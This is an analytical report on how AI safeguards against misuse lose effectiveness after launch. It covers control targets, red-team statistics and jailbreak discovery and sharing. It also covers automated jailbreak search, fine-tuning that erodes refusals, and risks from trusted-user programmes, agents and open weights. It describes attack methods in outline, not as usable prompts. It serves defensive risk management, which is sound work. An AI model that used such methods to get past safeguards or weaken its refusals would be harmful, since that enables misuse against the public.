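# How AI safeguards lose effectiveness after deployment, and how to keep checking them

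## Paired risk and control targets, and how a safeguard can fall short after launch

A safeguard is any measure that makes it harder to get harmful help from an AI model, such as training the model to refuse, screening conversations with software, banning accounts, or limiting who may use which features. Some of the most capable models can do dangerous things, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software. Developers release them anyway, arguing that the safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level. They base this argument mostly on tests run before launch. After launch, strangers look for ways around the safeguards, and the developer gives the model new tools and new users. Safeguards that were adequate at launch can therefore become inadequate, possibly without anyone noticing.

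Judging whether a safeguard is still good enough requires a written definition of "good enough". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, proposes a way to write one, adapted from aviation and nuclear power.

### From a tolerance to a pair of thresholds

The scheme starts with a risk tolerance, the maximum expected harm per year set by the developer or a regulator. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as a probability times a severity. When nobody can quantify the severity, they accept a described scenario with a probability attached, for instance at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In aviation, where the practice is mature, the US regulator requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about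 once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. In early 2025 Campos and colleagues knew of no AI developer that had explicitly set such a tolerance. Each company's tolerance was implicit in the protections it chose, and outsiders could not tell what it was.

Nobody can measure expected yearly harm directly, so the framework replaces it with two measurable proxies. The key risk indicator (KRI) represents the danger a model poses and is usually its score on a capability test. The key control indicator (KCI) represents how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they block. Once the KRI passes its threshold, the KCI must meet its own threshold, called the control target. If the developer cannot reach that target, Campos and colleagues want development to stop until it can.

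In one of their examples, which they label fictional, a developer whose model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must maintain "cyber security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They concede that current methods make such numerical links hard to establish. The example also covers only containment, which protects the model against theft but doesn't stop a paying customer from using a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards). For misuse by customers, they suggest other KCIs, either a score on a jailbreak benchmark or the number of jailbroken interactions per month. A developer can measure the benchmark score before launch but can count jailbroken interactions only once the model is in use. The monthly count is much more closely related to the harm that the tolerance is meant to limit.

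Setting any two of the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third. In principle, a developer could choose a capability level and build protection to match. In practice, Campos and colleagues observe, few protections exist against the gravest risks, so the level of protection is more or less fixed and capability is what a developer can vary.

Company practice only partly matches this scheme. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, without stating the likelihood or severity of harm, which makes it hard to work out how much protection a given threshold requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks one company down for listing benchmarks without thresholds. A recent example follows the if-then form.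 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and reports significantly stronger protections as a result. But "stronger" doesn't set a control target, which needs a specific value that a later test could show the safeguards have missed.

### The layers of safeguards in a deployed model

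Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection and disruption of misuse after it occurs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers, describes the same layers in its report on frontier mitigations and is fairly candid about the limits of each.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for declining them. This changes the model's behavior but leaves the underlying capability in place, so a jailbreak can still bring it out.

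Input and output classifiers are separate programs that score the user's request and the model's reply, and block what looks harmful. Some are general language models given a short instruction, some are trained specifically for the task, and some are probes, which are small classifiers that work on the model's internal activity. Probes take little compute to run but generally need retraining for each new model version. With any classifier, catching more attacks means raising more false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse. Complaints from customers whose work is wrongly flagged give a developer a continuing reason to loosen a classifier after launch.

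Monitoring covers what real-time blocking misses. Software searches stored conversations for patterns, and human reviewers slowly check a small number of flagged cases. Ziosi and colleagues point out that monitoring mainly detects and escalates problems. It lowers risk only if somebody acts on the signal in time.

Account bans are one such action. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes disabling an account, banning the same user's other accounts and trying to detect new ones as they are opened. A ban therefore sets an attacker back by about as much as it takes to get a new account.

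Identity checks and access tiers limit who can use the most dangerous features. Axios reported that OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. This protection lasts as long as the group stays small and its members keep their accounts secure.

### How much risk the safeguards must remove

Write R0 for the expected yearly harm from the model with no safeguards, and E for the share of that harm that all the layers together remove. The residual risk, what remains after the safeguards have had their effect, is then

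R = R0 × (1 − E).

The tolerance T requires R ≤ T. Dividing by R0 and rearranging gives the control target:

E ≥ 1 − T/R0.

The tolerance from the Cybench example, a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million loss, can also apply to misuse by customers. This makes T an expected loss of $5 million per year. If the unprotected model carried a 10% yearly chance of the same loss, R0 would be $50 million, or 10T, and the safeguards would have to remove at least 90% of the risk.

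A given shortfall in E matters more as R0 grows. The table gives the minimum E for several levels of unprotected risk, and the residual risk if E then falls five percentage points below that minimum.

| Risk without safeguards (R0) | Minimum E | Residual risk after a five-point slip |
|---|---|---|
| 2T | 50% | 1.1T |
| 10T | 90% | 1.5T |
| 20T | 95% | 2T |
| 100T | 99% | 6T |

A slip that hardly matters for a mildly dangerous model puts a very dangerous one at six times the tolerance.

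Neither R0 nor E can be observed directly. Developers don't release the unprotected model to the public, so R0 has to be estimated with a risk model, and E is defined relative to R0. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to build risk models, combining test results with expert estimates of who the attackers are and how much time they would spend. The formula also simplifies by treating E and R0 as independent. A more capable model is a more attractive target, so as R0 rises, better attackers may lower E.

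### Why a 90% block rate does not mean 90% less risk

A measured block rate can be a poor substitute for E in the formula, because E counts harm rather than attempts and the two values can differ widely.

Some attackers account for much more of the expected harm than others. Suppose amateurs make 90 of a year's 100 attempts but account for only a fifth of the expected harm, and skilled attackers make the other ten and account for the rest. Safeguards that stop every amateur and no skilled attacker block 90% of attempts but prevent only 20% of the expected harm, so E is 20%. If R0 is 10T, the residual risk is 8T. A test's block rate can overstate E in the same way, because easy prompts are the easiest to collect and all prompts count equally unless someone chooses to weight them differently.

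Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently had a 90% chance of failing, an attacker would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 90% chance in 22. Real attempts are not independent, which can make matters worse. After one success with a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests, the attacker's next request is less likely to fail.

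The block rate can also understate how much harm a safeguard prevents. A serious project may need many answers in a row, and a safeguard that interrupts most of them could remove more than 90% of the harm, particularly if each failure risks a ban. The block rate is therefore not a reliable lower or upper bound on E. Uplift models are an attempt to relate the two, using the time attackers lose to the safeguards and what the model can do to estimate added harm.

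Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers can overstate their combined protection. Two layers that each stop 90% of attacks stop 99% together only if their failures are independent. If the same attacks beat both, the second layer adds nothing. This is a good reason to test layers both individually and in combination, as the Frontier Model Forum describes developers doing. Combined tests can also reveal weaknesses that no component has on its own.

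Astra's launch shows that a better block rate doesn't necessarily mean lower residual risk. *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post relaying OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The share that gets through therefore fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But Astra is also the more dangerous model. Even if refusal rates measured E fairly, residual risk would have fallen only if R0 grew by a smaller factor between the two models, and the refusal figures don't measure R0.

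### Three ways to fall short after launch

Suppose a developer has done all this properly, and on launch day E and R0 really are 90% and 10T. Residual risk then equals the tolerance. It can later rise above the tolerance in two ways, and a third failure can hide either of them.

The safeguard can weaken, which lowers E. This can happen when somebody finds and shares a jailbreak, or when the developer loosens a classifier or ships an updated model with a probe trained on the previous one. If E drops from 90% to 80%, residual risk doubles. The Frontier Model Forum says that safeguard efficacy "can degrade" as attackers develop new methods, and the UK AI Security Institute also states in its principles for evaluating safeguards that robustness can change after launch.

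The target can become too low if R0 rises, even if every safeguard works exactly as it did at launch. Campos and colleagues point to post-training enhancements. Better prompting, scaffolding (software that lets a model work through long tasks) and external tools can all make a model more capable without new training. They also want developers to watch external KRIs, such as growing criminal use of language models. If R0 doubles to 20T, the target must rise from 90% to 95%. A safeguard that still removes 90% of the risk then leaves twice the tolerated amount, but a dashboard that tracks only the KCI won't show the problem.

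The measurement can go stale, which adds no harm by itself but leaves the developer relying on a number that is no longer accurate. Measurements can go stale with age, but a recent test can be stale too. If a developer has patched its safeguards against last year's jailbreak prompts, rerunning those prompts will produce an excellent score even if newer attacks succeed. On the capability side, Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" problem, in which developers compare each model with the previous one or with a competitor's, so every step can look small while the absolute risk climbs.

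Distinguishing these failures is useful in practice because they need different remedies. Patching a classifier restores E but doesn't correct a target that was set for a weaker model. Raising the target doesn't help if nobody knows the current E.

A developer can build in a safety margin before launch. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI models, calls for a margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, attackers circumventing the safeguards, and limitations in the assessment itself. The first two correspond to R0 and E. The third covers more than staleness, since a test that failed to bring out the model's full ability was already wrong on the day it was run. In the running example, an E of 90% is enough to meet the tolerance, and launching with 95% halves the residual risk to T/2. R0 could then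 double, or E could fall back to 90%, before residual risk exceeded T. If both happened, residual risk would be 2T. Company frameworks often leave out such margins, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

With or without a margin, a launch test covers one system, one set of attackers and one date. The system is a particular model version with particular classifiers, tools and access rules, and it can change quickly. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card covering "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. The attackers are a red team, people paid or rewarded to get past the safeguards, with limited skill and time. Many developers give them more access than a real adversary would have, which makes the test more conservative, but the red team still can't try attacks that nobody has invented yet. The European Commission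 code therefore requires a developer to report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release "would no longer hold".

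## How jailbreaks are found and spread after launch

The most foreseeable of those conditions is probably that someone outside the company finds a universal jailbreak and shares it. Few people look for one before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the model family that includes Sol, describes four private organisations testing the safeguards for a little over a month. After launch, anyone with an account can search for a jailbreak for as long as the model is on sale.

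### From one discovery to many users

Hobbyists, academics, security professionals and criminals all look for jailbreaks, and most of them fail. Eventually someone succeeds and can keep the technique private, report it to the developer (some developers pay for reports), sell it or post it. Sales leave little public trace, so it is hard to say how common they are. Posts are easier to observe. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, mentions developers defending against common attacks that are already spreading on the internet.

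Other people then try the technique on different requests and models, and when the developer blocks it, they look for a small change that makes it work again. Eventually someone turns it into text that anyone can paste into a chat window, and from then on a user needs no skill at evading safeguards.

So one person spends time discovering a jailbreak, and each later user only has to copy it. If discovery takes D hours, copying takes c hours and n people use the result, the average time per user is D/n + c hours. The table assumes that copying takes ten minutes.

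| People using the jailbreak | Average time each if discovery took 7 hours | Average time each if discovery took 70 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 h 10 min | 70 h 10 min |
| 10 | 52 min | 7 h 10 min |
| 100 | 14 min | 52 min |
| 1,000 | 10 min | 14 min |

Making a jailbreak ten times harder to discover usefully delays the first success. But once a thousand people have it, the extra difficulty adds only about four minutes to the average time per person, and someone who copies the jailbreak spends none of that extra time. To slow down copiers, a developer has to raise c, for example by blocking the particular technique or banning the accounts that use it.

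Universal jailbreaks are the most useful ones to copy. OpenAI estimates that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and people who have a universal jailbreak don't need a new one each time. A jailbreak doesn't guarantee harm, though. AISI cautions that a model's compliance with forbidden requests doesn't show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could act on them.

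### What a clean red-team test can rule out

The best result a red team can report before launch is that it found no jailbreaks. Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how reassuring such a result is. If the team finds none in N hours of trying, the 95% upper bound on the discovery rate is about 3/N per hour. At a constant rate of λ discoveries per hour, the chance of making none in N hours is e^(−λN). The bound is the value of λ at which this chance is 5%, which gives λN = ln 20, or about 3.

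Suppose a red team spends 1,000 hours and finds no universal jailbreak. The upper bound on the discovery rate is then 3 per 1,000 hours. If equally skilled members of the public then search for a total of 5,000 hours a week (for example, a thousand people at five hours each), the test result is consistent with an average of up to 15 discoveries a week.

Fifteen discoveries a week is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero, but much lower rates would still be a problem. If the true rate were a hundred times below the upper bound, the red team would find nothing 97% of the time, and the public would still make its first discovery after about seven weeks on average. To lower the upper bound to one discovery a year, the red team would have to search for about 780,000 hours without finding anything, which is nearly 400 years of full-time work for one person.

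The rate of discovery varies, although the calculation treats it as constant. Searchers tend to find the easy jailbreaks first, so the rate falls as those run out. It can also jump, because people learn from each other and one new idea may lead to many related attacks. Discoveries therefore come in clusters, and 15 in a week might all be versions of one trick. When a developer fixes a jailbreak that a red team found, the hours spent testing the old version are only weak evidence about the new one. A developer who patches on the last day of testing launches a system that has barely been tested in its final form.

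The assumption that the public is as skilled as the red team is even less reliable. Most public searchers are amateurs, and an attacker risks losing an account with every failed attempt. Testers may also have much better information. OpenAI let the GPT-5.6 testers read its safety monitor's reasoning and see in real time how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. If an average public hour is a hundredth as productive as a red-team hour, the ceiling falls from 15 discoveries a week to about eight a year. But the public also includes a few people who are better than anyone on the red team, and only one of them has to succeed. The arithmetic is most useful as a guide to scale. A thousand hours of red-teaming without a jailbreak is good evidence that there is none any expert could find in a day, but very weak evidence that a large crowd couldn't find one in a month.

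### How long experts have needed

Red teams often find jailbreaks in frontier models, and when they do, the time they needed is more informative than a bound. AISI, which has published the best-known measurements, found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested by late 2025. The forbidden answers these jailbreaks produced were about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

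| System | Misuse domain | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–25, unnamed | Biological | 10 minutes, using a publicly known flaw | AISI |
| Leading system released six months later, unnamed | Biological | Over 7 hours, using a new attack | AISI |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, with inside information | OpenAI |

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the rise from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The improvement is real, but the two times measure different things. In the first test, the expert took ten minutes to find and apply a flaw that was already public. In the second, the expert had to invent an attack, which took seven hours. If someone published that attack, the next expert could probably break the second system in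 minutes too, until the developer fixed it. The comparison also rests on one test of each system, and the systems may come from different companies.

The time needed to find a jailbreak depends about as much on the domain as on the date. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, AISI, 2025) reported five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI offers two explanations. Developers build some safeguard layers, such as extra monitoring models, for only one category of misuse, and a category with few innocent uses is easier to block without annoying customers. Results also vary widely between providers. AISI found that some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. A single "time to jailbreak" for the industry would therefore leave out most of what a developer needs to know. A developer with a control target for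 cyber misuse needs a measurement for cyber misuse on its own system.

AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every one, even though OpenAI made repairs between rounds. Some kept working through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and did not appear to lower the model's scores on public benchmarks. By launch on 9 July 2026, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

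AISI had the same inside access as the private testers, plus the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. An equally skilled outsider would presumably have needed longer, but OpenAI doesn't report how long testers without that access took. Testing both with and without it would show how much of the protection depends on attackers lacking inside information. That advantage may not last, because people who probe a safeguard for months can learn a good deal about how it behaves.

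As of 26 October 2026, no headlines on AISI's blog mentioned a newer time-to-jailbreak figure. The hours reported for jailbreaking GPT-5.6 predate Astra, whose safeguards OpenAI has since strengthened.

### The public claims about Claude Fable 5

AISI and OpenAI could check each other's findings, but claims that strangers post online are much harder to assess, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and soon afterwards a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards and obtained harmful cybersecurity and chemistry content. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that the posted examples did not prove a jailbreak of its core safeguards. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports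 that Anthropic argued, more specifically, that the demonstration had not bypassed the safety classifiers.

When people disagree about whether a jailbreak has occurred, both sides could be partly right. A user may get the model to answer a request it should have declined, while the classifiers, which cover a narrower range of very dangerous material, block nothing. Whether that counts as a jailbreak depends on which layer the control target covers. A developer who hasn't settled this before launch will end up arguing about definitions in the first week afterward.

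Katie Moussouris, an outsider who runs the security company Luta Security, read a White House report on a Fable jailbreak after Anthropic shared the report with her. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she said the report concerned IT experts asking for help finding and fixing bugs, which she called "the model working as intended" for cyberdefense. She also said Anthropic was not paying her. She was assessing that report, so her judgment doesn't settle Pliny's claim about chemistry.

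0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* counts how many jailbreaks worked on successive Anthropic models. It found 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The figures are 0DIN's own, and the security firm offers a scanner for known attacks. It calls the 11 a minimum because testing ended early when Anthropic suspended the model under a US government directive. If even a few of the 11 are real, anyone who already had them could use them on a brand-new model without having to find new ones.

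### Automated search

Attackers can also use computers to search for jailbreaks, which takes less skill but requires paying for computing time. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that search would have cost a little over $1 million.

OpenAI tried the best attack from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards running, the attack succeeded 10% of the time, and this fell to 0% after OpenAI made repairs. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model scored 83.0%, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability.

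Finding the attack cost a million dollars for a 10% success rate, which seems expensive when AISI's experts often needed only hours. However, the searcher pays only once, and others can then copy the attack for almost nothing. The 0% result also applies only to that attack, and a new search could find others. In February 2026, AISI announced its own automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

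For now, the developer has some advantage in automated searches for jailbreaks. It can run millions of attempts on its own machines, while an outsider has to send them through accounts that the developer monitors and can ban. OpenAI plans to keep its automated search running throughout deployment, which would give it a chance of finding new jailbreaks first. Developers lose this advantage with open-weight models, which anyone can attack on their own hardware.

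### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust against adaptive adversarial prompts, which an attacker keeps changing in response to the defense. The proof, by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, extends the logic of Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent, mechanically checkable set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. According to CADE's *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails*, Vassilev concludes that no finite set of safety rules can be effective against every adversarial prompt that people may devise over time.

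The result depends on three conditions: the set of rules is finite and fixed, the attacker can keep writing new prompts without limit, and a single successful prompt counts as failure. It presumably also requires the model to remain useful, since a guardrail that blocked every prompt would be perfectly robust.

Under those conditions a successful prompt exists, but finding it could take any length of time, and NIST doesn't claim otherwise. If the only test is whether such a prompt exists, a safeguard that takes ten minutes to break and one that takes a thousand years are equally imperfect. According to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*, NIST says developers can still harden their systems, and it recommends continuous testing and updating instead of a "one and done" approach.

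The theorem also applies to updated rules, which are still finite, so some other prompt will get past them. But an update can make the old prompt useless, and attackers then have to find a new one. A developer with a control target needs to know how the effort this takes compares with the effort people are willing to make, and can learn this only from measurements like AISI's.

### Stronger safeguards and the time to failure

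Developers can fairly object that their safeguards keep getting better. The 40-fold rise in expert time, 0DIN's falling counts and the jump in refusals from Sol to Astra all support this. According to OpenAI's system card, the safety score for responses to severe biological requests, measured before any monitor steps in, also rose from 0.943 for Sol to 0.998 for Astra.

Progress has been less steady than a comparison of two models suggests. On the same biology measure, GPT-5.4 scored 0.961 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.958, so Sol was slightly worse than both predecessors. Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a general capability test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). It concludes that robustness depends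 mostly on how much effort developers put into defenses. A company that reduces that effort could release a more capable model with weaker safeguards.

Steady improvements to safeguards only delay the first universal jailbreak. Suppose that, at the public's rate of searching, it appears after one week on average. Making the safeguards ten times harder to break raises the average to ten weeks, but if the model is available for a year, the chance of at least one discovery is still above 99%. A hundredfold improvement raises the average to 100 weeks and lowers the yearly chance to about 40%, so the developer may well replace the model before anyone breaks it. But this assumes that the public doesn't search harder when the model is more capable.

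Delaying attackers is useful even if the safeguard eventually fails. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it in practice. Its value depends on the threat. Ten weeks might be enough for software companies to fix flaws that a new model has helped them find, but it would help much less with a biological attack, because defenses against one can take years to build.

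## Fine-tuning and wider access

A universal jailbreak defeats the same system that the red team tested. Developers can also change that system after launch, so the launch result describes a product that some customers no longer use. Fine-tuning, the best-studied example, trains the model further on a customer's own data, such as a bank's past support conversations. With a closed model, the customer uploads the data, and the developer runs the training and hosts the result. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing such services, notes that providers don't repeat their expensive safety training afterwards and implicitly assume that the model will still refuse the requests it refused before.

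### How harmless data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 rated most harmful on a five-point scale. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised its share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

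Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards, though less. After one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Safeguards against malware and fraud were among those that weakened most consistently, so an average over all topics can hide a larger drop in the topic that a cyber control target covers.

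Those models are long outdated, but newer ones can fail in the same way. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two methods to fine-tune two open models on harmless Alpaca examples. One method adjusted all the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The other, LoRA, left the original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

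| Model | Method | Before tuning | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Commercial services typically use LoRA or a similar method, so the 100-example figures probably overstate the effect of a small upload to one. The 44.8% figure is harder to dismiss. Extra safety training beforehand didn't reliably help. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on 256 additional safety examples, which lowered its share to 0%, but training on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 85.7%.

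Guo and colleagues argue that a model tuned on harmless data, such as recipes and homework questions, still recognises a harmful request, but that tuning disturbs a late step that turns recognition into refusal. When they copied the final layer's internal activity from the original model into the tuned one, they restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. *DataShield* (2026) also concludes that harmless tuning leaves the model's perception of harm intact and makes it more compliant in general. An older explanation, that a few examples happen to conflict with the safety training, accounts for only part of the effect. Llama still answered more than half of the harmful requests after being tuned on the 100 examples that conflicted least.

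Other researchers have found much less damage. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four small models on maths, science and reading tasks, and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally became more common early in training and rarer later. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only the one-billion-parameter model, the smallest, had become less safe on average.

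*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports substantial damage from LoRA tuning one of those two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, on one of the same tasks, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. Differences in training settings, test questions or automated judges could explain the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that changing the questions or the judge alone can change the conclusion.

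The problem seems to persist in larger models, at least up to 32 billion parameters. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 after harmless tuning, and describes this as a substantial increase. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, kept refusing most harmful requests, but that tuning could make the answers it did give more toxic. A KCI that only counts refusals would miss the increase in toxicity.

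Guo and colleagues leave open whether frontier-scale models behave the same way. A developer therefore has to measure how much a customer's fine-tuning file will weaken the model's refusals, rather than look it up.

### Defenses for fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning on a customer's file changes the model but not a classifier that runs as a separate program. The classifier keeps scoring requests and replies as before, provided the developer still sends the tuned model's traffic through it. Probes, however, would generally need retraining for each tuned model because tuning alters the internal activity they read.

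Even a fully separate classifier can misjudge a fine-tuned model's output. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered unsafe questions with a single letter, and that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. In a live product, these false alarms would be annoying but not dangerous, though a classifier might also miss replies that are unsafe.

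Keeping the classifiers helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee that the control target is still met. Suppose refusals remove 80% of the harm and classifiers remove 75% of what remains, so E is 95%, just enough for a model with an R0 of 20T. If tuning cuts the refusals' contribution to 20% and the classifiers work as well as before, E falls to 80% and residual risk rises to 4T. The classifiers may also remove less than 75% of the remaining harm. A combined test at launch gives little evidence of how well they handle requests that the model refuses, so they need a separate test behind a model that doesn't refuse.

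Screening the training data is the obvious defense, but it worked badly in 2023. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 21 of the 100 harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used for training, and the filter on its fine-tuning service stopped none of them. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so better screening was already possible. But GPT-4 missed a second set of ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful, and training on those raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst score to 87.3%. Screening for harmful content also gives no grounds for rejecting Alpaca. *DataShield* targets the problem more directly by proposing to filter out data that degrades safety, whether or not it looks harmful.

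Another option is to add safety examples. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 of them into Alpaca, the harmful share was 21.8% instead of 31.8%, and using 1,000 did not lower it further. Guo and colleagues had far more success by adding them after the customer's training. Ten examples brought the share back to 0% after a 100-example tuning run, and 50 did the same after a 5,000-example run. The models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the repair looks short enough to run routinely after every customer job.

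The developer can also test the tuned model before anyone uses it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) suggests comparing safety before and after tuning. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a way to automate this with an AI agent that examines the original model, the tuned model and the training file, then gives a risk score from 0 to 10. Such tests are better at catching accidents than sabotage. Qi and colleagues built a tuned model that gave answers rated most harmful to only 4.2% of standard test requests, but to 63.3% under conditions that only its maker would know to try.

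OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on its developer forum, quotes a notice saying that existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, models that customers have already tuned will keep running until the company retires their base models. These tuned models will need working safeguards for as long as they run, even after customers can no longer create new ones.

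### Platforms, exemptions, trusted users and agents

Many changes of access leave the weights alone and still alter the system that the red team tested.

| Change | Layer weakened or lost | What still holds from the launch measurement |
|---|---|---|
| New cloud platform | Monitoring and bans, if another company now handles them; classifiers, if the platform doesn't run the same ones | The model's own refusals |
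| Exemption from monitoring or data retention | Searches of stored conversations and human review | Real-time blocking |
| Trusted-user programme | Refusals or classifiers, loosened on purpose | Little, for these users |
| Added tools | No layer directly, but the model can now carry out what it could only describe | Blocking of plain chat requests |
| Longer agent runs | Checks on user messages, which become rarer | Little, for long tasks |

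Offering a model through a cloud platform can change who reviews flagged content. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft employees do this, according to the Frontier Model Forum, so a launch test of OpenAI's own review team wouldn't show how well they do it. A ban on one platform also has no effect on another unless the two companies share information about abusers.

Exemptions from data retention can make safeguards look more effective than they are. Some customers have good reasons to want their conversations deleted, such as medical confidentiality. The developer then can't search those conversations later for patterns that its real-time systems missed. If its KCI is the number of jailbroken interactions found per month, that number will fall as more customers get exemptions, even if misuse is rising.

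In a trusted-user programme, the developer gives some people a less protected model. The Frontier Model Forum's examples include safety researchers and verified medical researchers who need to discuss pathogens. Identity checks and account security must then guard against misuse where the model's refusals have been relaxed, and the risk grows with the number of members. Suppose each account has a 0.5% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands. With 50 members, the chance of losing at least one account this way in a year is about 22%. With 1,000 members, it is over 99%, even though the safeguards are the same. A measurement made when the programme was small therefore doesn't apply once it has grown large.

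Tools and longer runs affect R0 as well as E, because an agent that can run code and browse the web for hours can do more harm per successful jailbreak. Longer runs also give safeguards fewer chances to intervene. If a check on user messages has a 5% chance of catching each harmful message, independently of the others, it has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one over 100 such messages. If the user gives an agent a single instruction and the agent does the rest, the same check has only one 5% chance. Monitoring the agent's actions could make up for this loss, but a launch test of a chatbot doesn't measure how well that monitoring works.

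### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware without the safeguards that sit outside it. According to AISI, the developer also permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, repair safeguards, control who has access and withdraw the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of Z.ai, which can protect the service it hosts but not the copies that people download. Open weights also benefit users, who can keep their data private and build on a version that no provider can change or discontinue.

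Anyone who copies a model's weights also gets its refusal training, but that training is easy to remove and sometimes weak to begin with. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found the safety measures of recent open models largely ineffective. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks, but retrying was enough to get past the refusals.

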